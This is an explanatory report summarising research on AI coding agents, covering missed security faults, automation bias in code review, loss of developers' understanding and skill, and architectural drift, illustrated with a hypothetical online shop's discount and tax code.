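The overall rate of security faults depends on the tasks chosen. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests and newer models did no better, but Sun and colleagues cite other work in which newer models produced fewer faults. Such tests focus on tasks where security faults are easy to make, so 45% is a poor estimate of the fault rate in everyday pull requests.

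### Why reviewers miss plausible faults

People tend to trust automated systems too much and check less as a result, which psychologists call automation bias. It can lead them to accept a wrong suggestion, such as the expiry rule with its passing test, or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, such as refund code that the agent never updated.

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (May 2026), Spinellis argued that automation bias is only part of the difficulty. A programmer who writes a change by hand has to understand the code first, because otherwise the change probably won't work. An agent's change already appears to work, so nothing tests the reviewer's understanding, and they can approve the change in the mistaken belief that they understand it.

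The reviewer therefore has to judge their own understanding, and people are often bad at this. Spinellis cites research in which people overestimated how well they could explain everyday devices such as a sewing machine. He also cites the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at a task overestimate their ability, and infers that junior programmers are more likely to accept faulty AI-written code.

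His last point is that a language model's faulty code tends to look like correct code, because the model produces the most probable continuation of a text. People make mistakes for many reasons, including slips, overload and overconfidence, and a colleague who thinks differently can often notice them. The copied security faults fit his point well, although human programmers also copy their neighbours' mistakes.

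*Securing AI-Generated Code* cites research in which developers trusted AI-written code too much, skipped careful review and rated it more secure than human-written code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled experiment in which expert developers received AI-written review comments. They found more minor faults but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time, apparently because the comments drew their attention elsewhere.

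However, the open-source reviewers that Rahman and colleagues surveyed said they were less willing to accept a change from an AI than from a person. Both findings could be right, because a maintainer has little reason to trust a stranger's code, while a supervisor who asked for the code may be hoping that it is finished.

There is much less evidence on the effect of experience. No recent study seems to have tested Spinellis's claim about junior programmers directly, by planting known faults in agent-written code and counting how many junior and senior reviewers find. The Microsoft study by Butler and colleagues did plant bugs, but to measure how labels about the code's author affected reviewers' ratings. Without a direct test, it is reasonable to expect experienced programmers to catch more faults like the uncopied list. It is less clear that they would do better with the expiry date, because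 the knowledge needed to catch that fault has little to do with programming.

### Human code has hidden faults too

People also write faulty code and write tests that share their misunderstandings, so the relevant question is whether agents' code is worse.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five agents with 4,027 by people, from December 2024 to July 2025. The human pull requests came from projects that also received pull requests from agents.

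| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged changes reversed within 90 days | 6.1% for OpenAI Codex, 14.5% for Devin; the other three similar to people | 11.5% |
| Pull requests with a suspicious security pattern | 2.9% overall, from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code | 4.6% |

On these measures, the choice of agent matters more than whether the author is an agent or a person. Claude Code's high figure may partly reflect the size of its pull requests, since the median one changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. The agents are also more than a year old, and people may have given them easier tasks than they kept for themselves.

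Neither measure detects hidden faults well. A team reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem, so a change with an undiscovered fault counts as a success. The security figures come from searching the code for suspicious text patterns, which can flag harmless code and fail to notice that a necessary check is missing.

In a more direct comparison, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same request on top of either human-written or agent-written code, both of which had passed the hidden tests. Success rates differed by less than 4 percentage points for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 96.5% of the time on human code and 95.9% on agent code. Once someone has verified an agent's code, it seems to be nearly as good to build on as a person's.

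Even if agents make mistakes no more often than people do, a team would have more faults if agents increase the number of changes. Suppose a team used to merge 100 changes a month, and a careful reviewer missed faults in 3 of them. With agents, the team produces 51% more changes, the increase Meta reported, and the reviewer copes by trusting the tests. If about 5% of merged changes are now faulty, the number of faulty changes rises from 3 a month to about 8.

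## Understanding code written by an agent, and keeping the skill

On 30 November, customers write to the shop because the checkout rejects a discount code that their email says is still valid. Tests and review both missed the fault, so somebody has to find it in code that an agent wrote. How quickly they find it depends on whether they understand this program and whether they know how to program.

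Understanding a program means being able to say what its code does, why, and what would happen if someone changed it. Agents could weaken this understanding without weakening programming skill, or the reverse. A senior engineer who accepts a thousand-line change to a checkout system without reading it can still program but no longer knows how the system works. A student may be able to describe what an agent's program does but unable to write or repair one.

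### What understanding is for

Someone who understands the checkout code can diagnose the failure faster. If they know that `has_expired` compares two dates, they can check that function first. Otherwise they or an agent must trace a rejected order through the checkout page, the server and the database.

Understanding the code also helps a reviewer judge later changes. Suppose an agent proposes to delete the record of what customers paid for each item, because the checkout never reads it. A reviewer who knows that the refund code reads it will reject the change.

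Somebody also has to answer for the system. If an accountant asks why the shop recorded $1.44 of tax on an order instead of $1.60, the supervisor should be able to explain that the shop subtracts the discount before calculating tax, and say who decided that. This takes less detailed knowledge than diagnosing a fault, since the accountant needs the rule and not the line of code.

Researchers test comprehension by asking people about particular code, planting faults in it for them to find, or having them extend it. They test programming skill with new problems or questions about general concepts, usually without AI help. Comprehension tests also partly measure skill, because a good programmer can work out the answer to a question about code they barely remember.

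### Students who let an agent write their code

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students at two US colleges built a small web game, a version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or column.

The researchers randomly gave half the students an agent that edited their files, showed each edit as a diff and summarised what it had done. The other half got a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only generic snippets of a few lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Everyone had 50 minutes.

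The students then answered 12 unannounced questions about the code they had just submitted. A language model tailored the questions to each student's files. Finally, the students had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. For this part, everyone had only the chatbot.

Students who used the agent met more of the original requirements and finished sooner than those who used a chatbot, but they understood their code less. The difference in comprehension, measured by Cohen's *d* (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores), was above 0.8. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.8 means the average chatbot user scored higher than about 79% of the agent users.

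| What the question asked | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these functions and page elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two versions that do the same thing is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

The largest gap is in the second row, which is mostly a test of memory. People recognise lines they typed themselves, but a supervisor rarely needs that skill. The 23-point gap on the code's purpose is more worrying, because a reviewer who doesn't know what a function is for can't tell whether a later change breaks it.

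The groups did equally well on the last type of question, which comes closest to judging a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved but not the code behind it. Either way, the main result doesn't show that agent users were worse at every part of comprehension.

In the extension task, agent users scored about 4 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −16 to 24, so the study doesn't establish which group was better. The researchers think two effects cancelled out. They estimate that better starting code raised the agent users' scores by about 18 points and that weaker comprehension lowered them by about 20. These estimates are less reliable than the comparison between the groups because the study did not assign comprehension at random.

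Using the agent also made differences in skill harder to see in the finished games. Among students who used a chatbot, those who scored higher on a background quiz built better games. Among those who used the agent, lower scorers submitted games about as good as those of higher scorers but understood them less. A manager who looks only at finished work could therefore miss that a developer doesn't understand it.

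How the agent users reviewed edits seemed to matter too. The 7 who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for the 6 who at some point accepted changes automatically by sending the next prompt. The first group also had stronger backgrounds (71% against 60% on the quiz), and some students used more than one method. The pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for background, but with so few people it needs to be confirmed by further research. Even the students who reviewed file by file scored below the average chatbot user.

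The game was a small task, and the participants were students who had no reason to care about its code after that day. Professionals who expect to maintain a system might read more of its code. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is far weaker than current models. A stronger agent might give people even less reason to look at the code, or it might write code that is easier to follow.

### Smaller gaps in other experiments

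In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested 35 students, academics and professional developers on three short programs. Each participant wrote one by hand, wrote another with an AI chat assistant, and read only the task description for the third. The experimenter then planted faults in all three and asked the participants to find them.

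Participants found 88.5% of the faults in code they had written by hand, 80% in code they had produced with AI, and 67% in code they had never seen. Their average search times were 2 minutes 3 seconds, 2 minutes 33 seconds and 4 minutes 8 seconds, respectively. Working with AI therefore gave them most, but not all, of the understanding that comes from writing code by hand. Those who copied more of the assistant's code and pasted more of the task description into their prompts took longer per fault.

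The AI had saved about 10 minutes of programming, and the later search took only 30 seconds longer, so a developer would need about 20 such searches to use up that saving. But developers who had used the AI also missed more faults, and a single missed fault in a checkout could waste far more than 10 minutes. Each program was a single method, and the gap may be larger in a real system.

Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?* summarises an experiment in which 69 people each did one task with AI and one without, then answered questions about the result. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without. The difference was statistically significant only for open questions, such as why the participant had implemented something in a particular way, possibly because the AI had made that decision and the participant had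 never had a reason for it.

Qiao and Haque (2025), in *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming*, had 18 graduate students add features to an existing web application of about 3,800 lines, with and without the assistant GitHub Copilot. The students worked faster and passed more tests with Copilot, but their comprehension scores did not differ.

This may be partly because the study asked about the application's existing code, which no participant had written. Writing a feature by hand teaches a developer about that feature but not necessarily about the files around it. All participants also worked without Copilot first, so they knew the application better by the time they used Copilot, which could have hidden a loss of understanding. With 18 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

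None of these experiments tested people experienced with agents. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) came closest to comparing an agent with a tool people already knew. Its 20 students used Copilot regularly but had never used a coding agent. They completed 60% of tasks correctly with an agent, compared with 25% with Copilot, and spent half as much of their own time. But 55% said they understood Copilot's output better. This was their own rating rather than a test of their understanding, and the overall preference could be due to chance. One participant explained that "it's the bad code and errors that helps me understand" the changes.

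### Comprehension debt and knowledge debt

Several researchers describe lost understanding of code as a debt, by analogy with technical debt, which is the extra work that results later from releasing code that is quick to write but hard to change. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) defines "comprehension debt" as the gap between what a team knows about its code and what it must know to maintain it. *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses "knowledge debt" for what builds up when an agent makes changes that an individual developer can't fully understand. Writers use "cognitive debt" loosely to mean much the same thing.

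Before coding agents existed, the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers build up a theory of a system by working on it, and that this theory is the core of what they know. A team can lose that theory when a key developer leaves. When agents write the code, the team can lack it from the start, because nobody had to form it to get working code.

The comparison with debt usefully separates the time saved now from the time needed later, but it has limits. Some of the later work never has to be done, for example if the team soon deletes the code. And unlike a borrower, who knows how much they owe, a developer may not know what they have failed to understand.

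The evidence on whether people can judge their own understanding is more encouraging than Spinellis's argument that reviewers misjudge it. In the game experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who said they understood their code better generally did, and self-ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in scores. Oertel and colleagues also found that higher self-ratings went with faster fault-finding. These results show only that people who felt less sure tended to know less, so everyone could still be overconfident by a similar amount. The students in the game experiment who had used the agent still preferred it for new tasks, even though they knew about the gap in understanding.

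### Learning a skill with AI help

A developer who doesn't know a program can learn it by reading its code, if they have the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people acquire such skill when AI helps them with unfamiliar work. The 52 participants, mostly junior software engineers, had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that saw their code and would write the solution on request.

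Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, which published the study, reports that those who had used AI averaged 50% and those who had not averaged 67%. The AI users had finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be chance. The largest gap in quiz scores was in debugging (finding out why code fails), a skill a supervisor needs most when an agent gets stuck.

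The AI users worked in very different ways.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
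| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

People chose their own approach, so those in the bottom three rows may have been more curious or more able. The software site Engineer's Codex points out that the best score comes from just two people. It also objects that the quiz left out writing code, where AI helps most, and that it measured what people absorbed from a short tutorial rather than whether they developed a skill.

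The objection about the tutorial is fair, since nobody retested the engineers weeks later. The objection about writing code matters less for oversight, because supervising an agent mainly requires reading code, finding faults and understanding concepts, and the quiz concentrated on those.

Some evidence suggests that the loss lasts at least two days. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave 55 undergraduates at the University of New South Wales three introductory C programming problems. One group could use ChatGPT and the other only ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programs, compared with 69% for the search group. However, it scored lower on recall questions, with 41% against 53% immediately afterwards and 39% against 52% after 48 hours.

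The gap was there at the end of the session and hardly changed afterward, so the ChatGPT users seem to have learned less rather than forgotten faster. They also spent about 16 minutes on the problems, compared with 24 for the others, so some of the gap may come from less time with the material, although saving that time is also the reason people use the tool.

The recall questions mixed general programming concepts with details of the students' own solutions. After two days, 41% of the ChatGPT group couldn't reproduce any line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. This suggests they knew those programs poorly, but it doesn't show that they had become worse programmers. Bergh and Vassar also cite an earlier study of beginners learning Python, in which AI help improved performance and had no significant effect on retention a week later.

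AI may help people learn if they use it alongside practice rather than in place of it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and linked their online practice to contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns are consistent with those contests admitting people who use AI to support their practice and excluding those who use it instead of practicing. However, the study is observational, and the programmers are unusually dedicated.

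### The supervision paradox

Supervising an agent takes skills that people built by doing the work themselves. The more they delegate, the less they practise those skills, so heavy use of agents could weaken people's ability to oversee them. Some writers call this the supervision paradox.

Oertel and colleagues trace the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial automation. In the plants Bainbridge considered, the control system handles normal running and leaves the operator with the rare situations it can't manage. Those situations demand more skill than normal running, but the operator gets less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators intervene least often. She also noted that automated plants of the time depended on people who had learned by running them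 manually, and that later operators would not have that experience.

Programmers are in a somewhat better position than plant operators. An operator may have only minutes to prevent an accident, while a developer can often restore the previous version of the software and study the fault afterwards. Supervising an agent also involves reading code, which provides some practice. The skills most at risk are probably those the agent takes over completely, such as tracking down an obscure fault or designing a program from scratch.

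The claim that experienced engineers lose skill is mostly an inference. The experiments above lasted a few hours and mainly involved students or junior engineers. They show that people learn less about new material when AI does the work, but the paradox also depends on experts losing what they already know. Writers often support this with evidence from other activities. Mehra and colleagues, for example, mention research linking heavy use of satellite navigation to weaker spatial memory.

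Studies of working developers have mostly measured how they spend their time. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), respondents said that with AI they stepped through code with a debugger less often, had less control over design, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported finding and fixing bugs, and solving hard problems independently, about as often as before. They may be practising some of the same skills in a different way.

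In *From Assistants to Agents*, Appelt and Glauben (2026) observed 24 developers working in an unfamiliar codebase. The developers finished 62% faster with an agent than with an assistant that only answered questions, and they moved from active collaboration to passive supervision. Appelt and Glauben raise the concern that developers could lose skills, but they did not test for this.

Many developers say they are gaining skills. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft. 37% described doing work that had been beyond their reach, and some said they had learned new skills with AI. Engineers in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) also reported that AI helped them understand unfamiliar languages and old code faster. These are self-reports too, and a developer can complete a task in a new language with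 an agent without knowing the language. Still, a developer could lose practice in one area and gain it in another, and nobody seems to have measured whether the gains outweigh the losses.

A direct test would measure how well experienced engineers find faults without AI, and measure it again after a year or two in which some delegate heavily and others don't. Until someone runs that test, it is reasonable to worry that agents make experienced engineers less skilled, but too strong to say that they have. There is better reason to worry about people who have not yet acquired the skill. A developer quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) calls it a catch-22 that using AI well takes experience that people gained by working without it. A later section discusses what this means for careers.

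### Can an agent explain the code when someone needs to know?

Perhaps people don't need to keep this understanding in their heads, because an agent can explain any piece of code on request. Programmers once had to know the instructions a machine runs, but compilers now generate those instructions from the programmers' code, and hardly anyone reads them. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) predicts a similar division of labour, in which agents hold the software engineering knowledge and people hold knowledge of the organisation.

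The shop's November fault partly supports this view. An agent could probably find `has_expired` within a minute and explain that a code stops working on its expiry date. The shop manager can't read the function but would see the mistake immediately from that explanation. Plain explanations let people with domain expertise check decisions they couldn't see before.

But somebody has to ask for the explanation, and before the complaints arrived, nobody had a reason to question the expiry rule. Even if someone had asked, an agent that had misread the request might have presented its misreading as the intended rule. Asking for an explanation doesn't guarantee understanding either. The 6 students in the game experiment who asked the agent to explain their code averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, no better than agent users in general. In the Trio experiment, the few participants who asked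 about code after generating it did very well. Both groups are too small to settle this, but the kind of question people ask may well matter.

A deeper problem with comparing agents to compilers is that requests can be ambiguous. Every correct compiler preserves the single meaning of `today >= expires`, but "has not expired" has at least two meanings, and the agent picks one. A programmer who never looks at machine code can still find out exactly what the program will do by reading the source code. If they stop reading that too, they have only the request, which doesn't include the agent's decisions.

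Better agents would remove only part of this difference. An agent might become as reliable as a compiler at carrying out exact instructions, but someone would still have to notice when an instruction was incomplete. The analogy would work better if the team kept a specification precise enough to settle what such instructions leave open, and checked the code against it automatically. People would then need to understand the specification instead of the code. This seems achievable for something like the shop's expiry rule, which could be specified with a sentence and two test dates. The earlier evidence on incomplete and unread specifications suggests that it is much harder for a whole system.

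Compilers didn't entirely remove the need for low-level knowledge. Specialists still read machine code to investigate attacks or make software run as fast as possible. By analogy, fewer people might need to understand a program's code in future, but a team that relies on the program would still need access to someone who does.

### Keeping understanding and skill

Explaining a change before merging it helps the supervisor find gaps in their understanding while the change is still easy to stop. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership recommends that developers explain their design decisions in the pull request. For the discount codes, the developer might write that a code works through the end of its expiry date and that refunds return the amount paid. Writing down the expiry rule could have prompted them to check the function.

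An agent can also write such a description, and then it shows nothing about what the supervisor knows. A short conversation is harder to delegate. The reviewer could ask what happens to a refund if the discount code expires between the purchase and the return, and expect the supervisor to answer without the agent's help. This takes time from both people, so it makes most sense for code where mistakes would be serious. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) proposes a way to save some of that time. If a team's agents follow shared conventions, developers can understand much of the code from its familiar form, and tools could direct their attention to the parts that no convention covers.

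Seven of the developers interviewed by Oertel and colleagues limit what they have to explain by asking AI for smaller pieces of code at a time, and six deliberately spend longer studying the result. Others accept a weaker understanding when the code is simple or easy to check, which seems sensible for a throwaway script.

**Agents that teach** would try to restore the learning developers used to get from solving problems. Mehra and colleagues at the consultancy Accenture built SHIELD, a prototype that runs alongside a coding agent. In their example, a developer asks the agent to fix a program that resends failed payment messages. The agent makes the program wait longer after each failure and adds a random delay so that many computers don't retry at the same moment.

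SHIELD then works through these steps:

1. It records what the agent changed, the reasons the agent gave and the alternatives it considered.
2. It picks out concepts that the developer may not know, using a record of what they have shown they understand.
3. It puts a question in a queue, such as why the new waiting times help, and the developer answers when they choose.
4. If the answer reveals a gap, it offers a short lesson on this particular change.
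5. It checks whether the developer has understood the lesson and updates the record.

Because the lessons don't interrupt anyone, a busy developer can ignore them indefinitely. Several students in the game experiment felt no need to review changes once they could see the game working, and people like them may be the least likely to open the queue. The lessons also depend on the agent giving its real reasons. No user study has tested SHIELD yet, so there is no evidence that it improves understanding.

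**Practice without agents** is a more direct way to keep the skill. Mehra and colleagues report that researchers in aviation and medicine have proposed minimum amounts of unaided practice and training in simulated scenarios. Seven of the participants Oertel and colleagues interviewed already avoid AI on hobby projects or when they want to learn something new. A company would have to pay for the time, and half a day a week is a tenth of a developer's hours. Nobody seems to have tested how much practice an experienced engineer needs to keep their skill.

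Debugging is probably the best skill to start with, given Shen and Tamkin's results. Every month, the shop could plant a few faults in a copy of its checkout and have developers look for them without an agent. They would learn the shop's own code as they practised, and the team could keep the results to see whether its developers were getting slower.

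## Keeping control of the architecture

A developer who regularly debugs an online shop's checkout may still lose track of how the whole system fits together. An agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, apart from what it finds in the code and its standing instructions. It reads the files that seem relevant, solves the task and stops. After a few months of such changes, the system can be far from the design its developers intended, even though reviewers had good reason to accept each change. Software engineers call this architectural drift or erosion. Human teams cause it too, but they usually remember some of what they changed.

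### Three rules for one tax

Suppose the shop charges 8% sales tax, and three agent sessions over a few weeks each need to work out the tax on an order. Each session writes its own line:

```
tax = round(net * 0.08)            # checkout
tax = (net * 8 + 50) // 100        # refunds
tax = int(net * TAX_RATE + 0.5)    # monthly tax report
```

`net` is the price of the goods in cents, and `//` divides and drops any fraction. The lines look different but always give the same result at 8%, so every test passes.

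A new law then requires shops to round the tax on each item instead of on the whole order. A customer who buys two items at $1.30 each used to pay 21 cents in tax, because 8% of $2.60 is 20.8 cents. Now the 10.4 cents of tax on each item rounds to 10, so the customer pays 20 cents. The developer asks an agent to make the change. The agent searches for `round(` and corrects the checkout, and the developer remembers that refunds need the same edit. Nobody corrects the monthly report, so the shop still declares 21 cents to the tax office.

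For two items at $1.20, the error goes the other way, and the shop collects 20 cents but declares 19. These errors partly cancel in the monthly total, so the accountant may not notice them for a long time.

The reviewer of the third session's pull request could have prevented this, but only by knowing that the shop already calculated tax elsewhere. The diff didn't show the checkout and refund files because they hadn't changed. The diff for the new law has a similar gap, since it shows two correct edits but not where a third is needed.

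A new dependency can cause drift too. An agent building a sales dashboard might read the table of discount codes directly because that is the quickest way to get the data. The dashboard works, but anyone who later changes the table can break it. An agent can also undo an earlier decision. Suppose the developers chose to check discount codes only on the server. An agent that is told to speed up the checkout page might then add a second expiry check in the browser. This looks like a sensible improvement to a reviewer who doesn't know why the team kept the check in one place.

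*Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) describes similar problems in CCMenu, a Mac application that displays the state of software builds. Doernenburg had agents add support for GitLab, a service that runs such builds. CCMenu already had functions for constructing web addresses, but the agent duplicated their logic in several places. The copies often lacked features of the original, such as the option to use a different server for testing.

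The agent also declared an access token as required in functions where it should have been optional. When this later caused an error, the agent passed an empty string wherever there was no token. The program worked, but every such call now needed the workaround. The proper fix was to mark the token as optional by adding a question mark to the function's declaration. Doernenburg noticed the problem because of long experience with such code. This is one person's anecdote, and the agents ran on models that are now old. The newer of the two already needed less correction.

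### Building on agents' code

If agents make code harder to change, later work should fail more often on top of it. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested this with four models, starting from 1,377 tasks in real software projects. For each task, they took these steps:

1. They emptied the functions that the task would later change, leaving only the functions' names and inputs.
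2. They had an agent write the missing code. They kept its version if it passed the project's existing tests and had not already solved the later task.
3. They gave the same agent the later task twice, once on top of its own version and once on top of the original human version, and ran the same tests on both results.

The tasks came from four benchmarks, which gave 16 comparisons between agent and human code. Agents succeeded less often on agent code in 12 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points, equally often in one, and more often in three. The average drop was about 4 points for fixing bugs, 6 for adding features and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

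*Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, an abstract of the same experiment for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, says that agent code "consistently" led to more failures, which is too strong given the exceptions in the full paper. The abstract also emphasises that agent code became more complex, but the full paper found that standard measures of complexity mostly didn't predict which tasks would fail. A better predictor was a small change in how the code handled bad input or errors. For example, a reviewer could easily accept either a human version that stops with an error when a value is missing or an agent version that carries on with an empty one.

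The experiment probably misses much of the drift in the tax example, because people had already chosen the functions and their places in the system, and agents only filled in the functions. But the gap may have shrunk since then, as Cuadron and Gupta found only small differences in a similar comparison with newer models.

### What happens to projects that adopt agents

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) studied ordinary development in open-source projects. It compared projects that adopted agents, before and after their first agent-written pull request, with similar projects that had not. It separated projects with no sign of earlier AI use from those whose developers already used AI tools in their code editors.

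| Average change after adoption | No earlier AI tool (401 projects) | Earlier AI tool (167 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) per month | +36% | +4% |
| Lines added per month | +77% | +1% |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +18% | +17% |
| Complexity of the code | +35% | +35% |

In the right-hand column, only the rise in complexity is clearly more than chance, so projects that already used AI tools got more complex code without a clear gain in speed. But two months before adopting agents, their code was already more complex than that of the comparison projects, so agents probably didn't cause all of the increase. Most of the projects adopted agents between April and June 2025, so the results describe older agents.

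The share of duplicated lines barely changed in either group. But tools that measure duplication detect similar text, so they would probably miss the shop's three tax rules, which do the same thing in different words.

Code inside each part of a system can become more complex without the architecture getting worse. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) examined how the parts of 151 Java projects depended on each other. About half of the projects had adopted agents. Over the six months after adoption, their code grew 12.8% more than the code of similar projects. The number of structural problems, such as parts that depend on each other in a circle, rose by only 1.1%, though the estimate's uncertainty ranges from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complex code inside each part while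 respecting the boundaries between parts, but they did not test this.

This is the best evidence against the idea that agents quickly ruin a system's structure. However, the study could count only certain patterns of dependency and had no record of each team's intended design. The shop's three tax rules don't depend on each other, so they would not show up in such a count. Six months may also be too short for the harm from drift to appear, and the analysis often failed on the largest projects, where keeping control is probably hardest.

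### Asking an agent about the design

A developer who hears about the new tax law could ask an agent to list every place where the shop calculates tax. In *RepoProbe*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents answer questions about existing systems. They collected 500 questions developers had asked about 50 open-source projects averaging about 380,000 lines of code. Twenty models answered the questions using Claude Code, and an AI judge compared each answer with a checklist based on the answer the project had accepted.

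The best model, GPT-5.2, earned 62.7% of the available points, and no model answered more than 27.5% of the questions perfectly. Questions about architecture were not unusually hard. The average score was 54% on those questions and 51% on questions about implementation details.

Some questions need a complete answer. If an agent finds only two of the three tax rules, the shop files the wrong tax report. The developer can start from the agent's list, then search for the tax rate and check every file that produces a tax amount.

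Yang and colleagues also identified what they call edit bias, in which a model proposes new code instead of working out how the system behaves. It accounted for 10% to 24% of the low-scoring answers from the three models they examined. In one case, a user hit an error because Windows refused to create a symbolic link, a small file that points to another file, and asked whether the project could add a setting for where to save its logs. GPT-5.2 planned the new setting, but the same error would have occurred in any folder. The project's maintainer suggested copying the file instead of linking to it.

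The supervisor can cause this problem by asking for a particular change instead of describing what went wrong. A designer who knows the system may recognise that the request is a workaround, while an agent may simply carry it out.

These scores come from models released by early 2026, so current models may do better, although GPT-5.4 scored slightly below GPT-5.2. An AI model generated the checklists, and a good answer could lose points for differing from the accepted one.

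### If agents can rewrite code cheaply

An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues against the view, held by some developers, that structure matters less now because a team can have an agent replace bad code instead of maintaining it. According to the essay, a team that builds up too much cognitive debt can no longer make safe architectural decisions and has to follow whatever path its agents chose. Much of the essay's evidence comes from companies that sell developer tools.

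An experiment at SonarSource, which sells code-quality tools, gives the opposing view some support. For *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built six pairs of code repositories. The two versions in each pair behaved the same, but one had far fewer warnings from the company's code analyser. Claude Code attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, 660 runs in total.

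Cleaner code did not make the agent more successful. The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner versions and 92.1% on the messier ones. On the cleaner versions, it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for, and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. The company had a commercial interest in finding that messy code makes agents fail, so the lack of a difference in success is more convincing.

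But both versions in each pair had the same architecture, so the study can't show that architecture doesn't matter. It also measured single tasks rather than a year of changes. Most of the token savings came from tasks that involved several modules. When a task centered on one complicated piece of code, the agent used about as many tokens on either version.

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 models build programs and then extend their own code over several rounds. One program had to search Python code at first, then JavaScript and C++, and later three more languages. An agent that scatters rules for Python throughout the first version makes every later language harder to add.

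The agents could rewrite their programs in any round, but they changed a smaller share of the code as the rounds went on. The average cost of a round rose 2.2 times from start to finish. In 77% of runs, complexity became more concentrated in functions that were already complicated. Asking for better code improved the first version but did not slow the decline. The experiment shows that agents didn't choose to rewrite often enough to keep their code simple. It doesn't show that rewriting would have failed, since nobody told them to start again.

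Preserving things that the code doesn't contain is probably a greater obstacle to a rewrite than price. A round with GPT-5.5, the most successful model in the experiment, cost about $1.51. An agent can replace the shop's tax calculation in minutes if good tests define the right results, but it can't recover the tax that each customer paid over the past two years if the shop never stored it. A rewritten report must also still work with the accountant's software.

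When code is easy to rewrite, the code inside each part matters less, but the stored data and the connections between parts matter more. A team can replace the code inside a shop's tax calculation only if the rest of the shop's software doesn't depend on how that code works.

### Recording decisions and their reasons

An agent can follow an earlier decision only if it can find it. For the shop's tax, a developer might record this:

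> Calculate sales tax once, at checkout, and store it with each item. Refunds and reports must read the stored amount, because a refund has to return the tax the customer paid even if the law has changed since. The monthly report still calculates its own tax. We are replacing that code, so do not copy it.

A refund should repeat the tax the customer originally paid, so the more obvious solution, one shared function for calculating tax, would be wrong for refunds. A customer who bought the two $1.30 items before the law changed paid 21 cents in tax, but a shared function with the new rule would refund only 20. An agent told to remove duplicate code might make this mistake, and its tests could pass. Recognizing the problem is work for an experienced designer who understands both the shop's rules and its code.

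The last two sentences of the note follow Ghimire and Damian's advice that teams say which rules describe a goal rather than the current code. One project they studied banned a library that its code already used in 107 places. They also cite a census of open-source projects in which 74% of the instructions for agents gave no reason, which makes it hard to tell whether the decisions behind them still apply.

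*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) found that the decline in code quality after projects adopted agents occurred almost entirely in projects with no written rules or standards for agents. The study is observational, so the difference may arise because careful teams both write more rules and keep their code in better shape. Ghimire and Damian also cite an experiment in which a model followed the intended design more closely when it had an architecture document. Written decisions probably help, but agents follow instructions less well as a session goes on, so important decisions need something stronger than written instructions.

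### Rules that software can check

Source files normally name the other files and libraries they use. A program can compare these names with a list of permitted connections and reject any change that adds a connection not on the list. For example, the shop could allow only its tax module to use `TAX_RATE`. This check would have stopped the monthly report from calculating its own tax, but it would have missed the checkout and refund rules, which contain the rate as a plain number.

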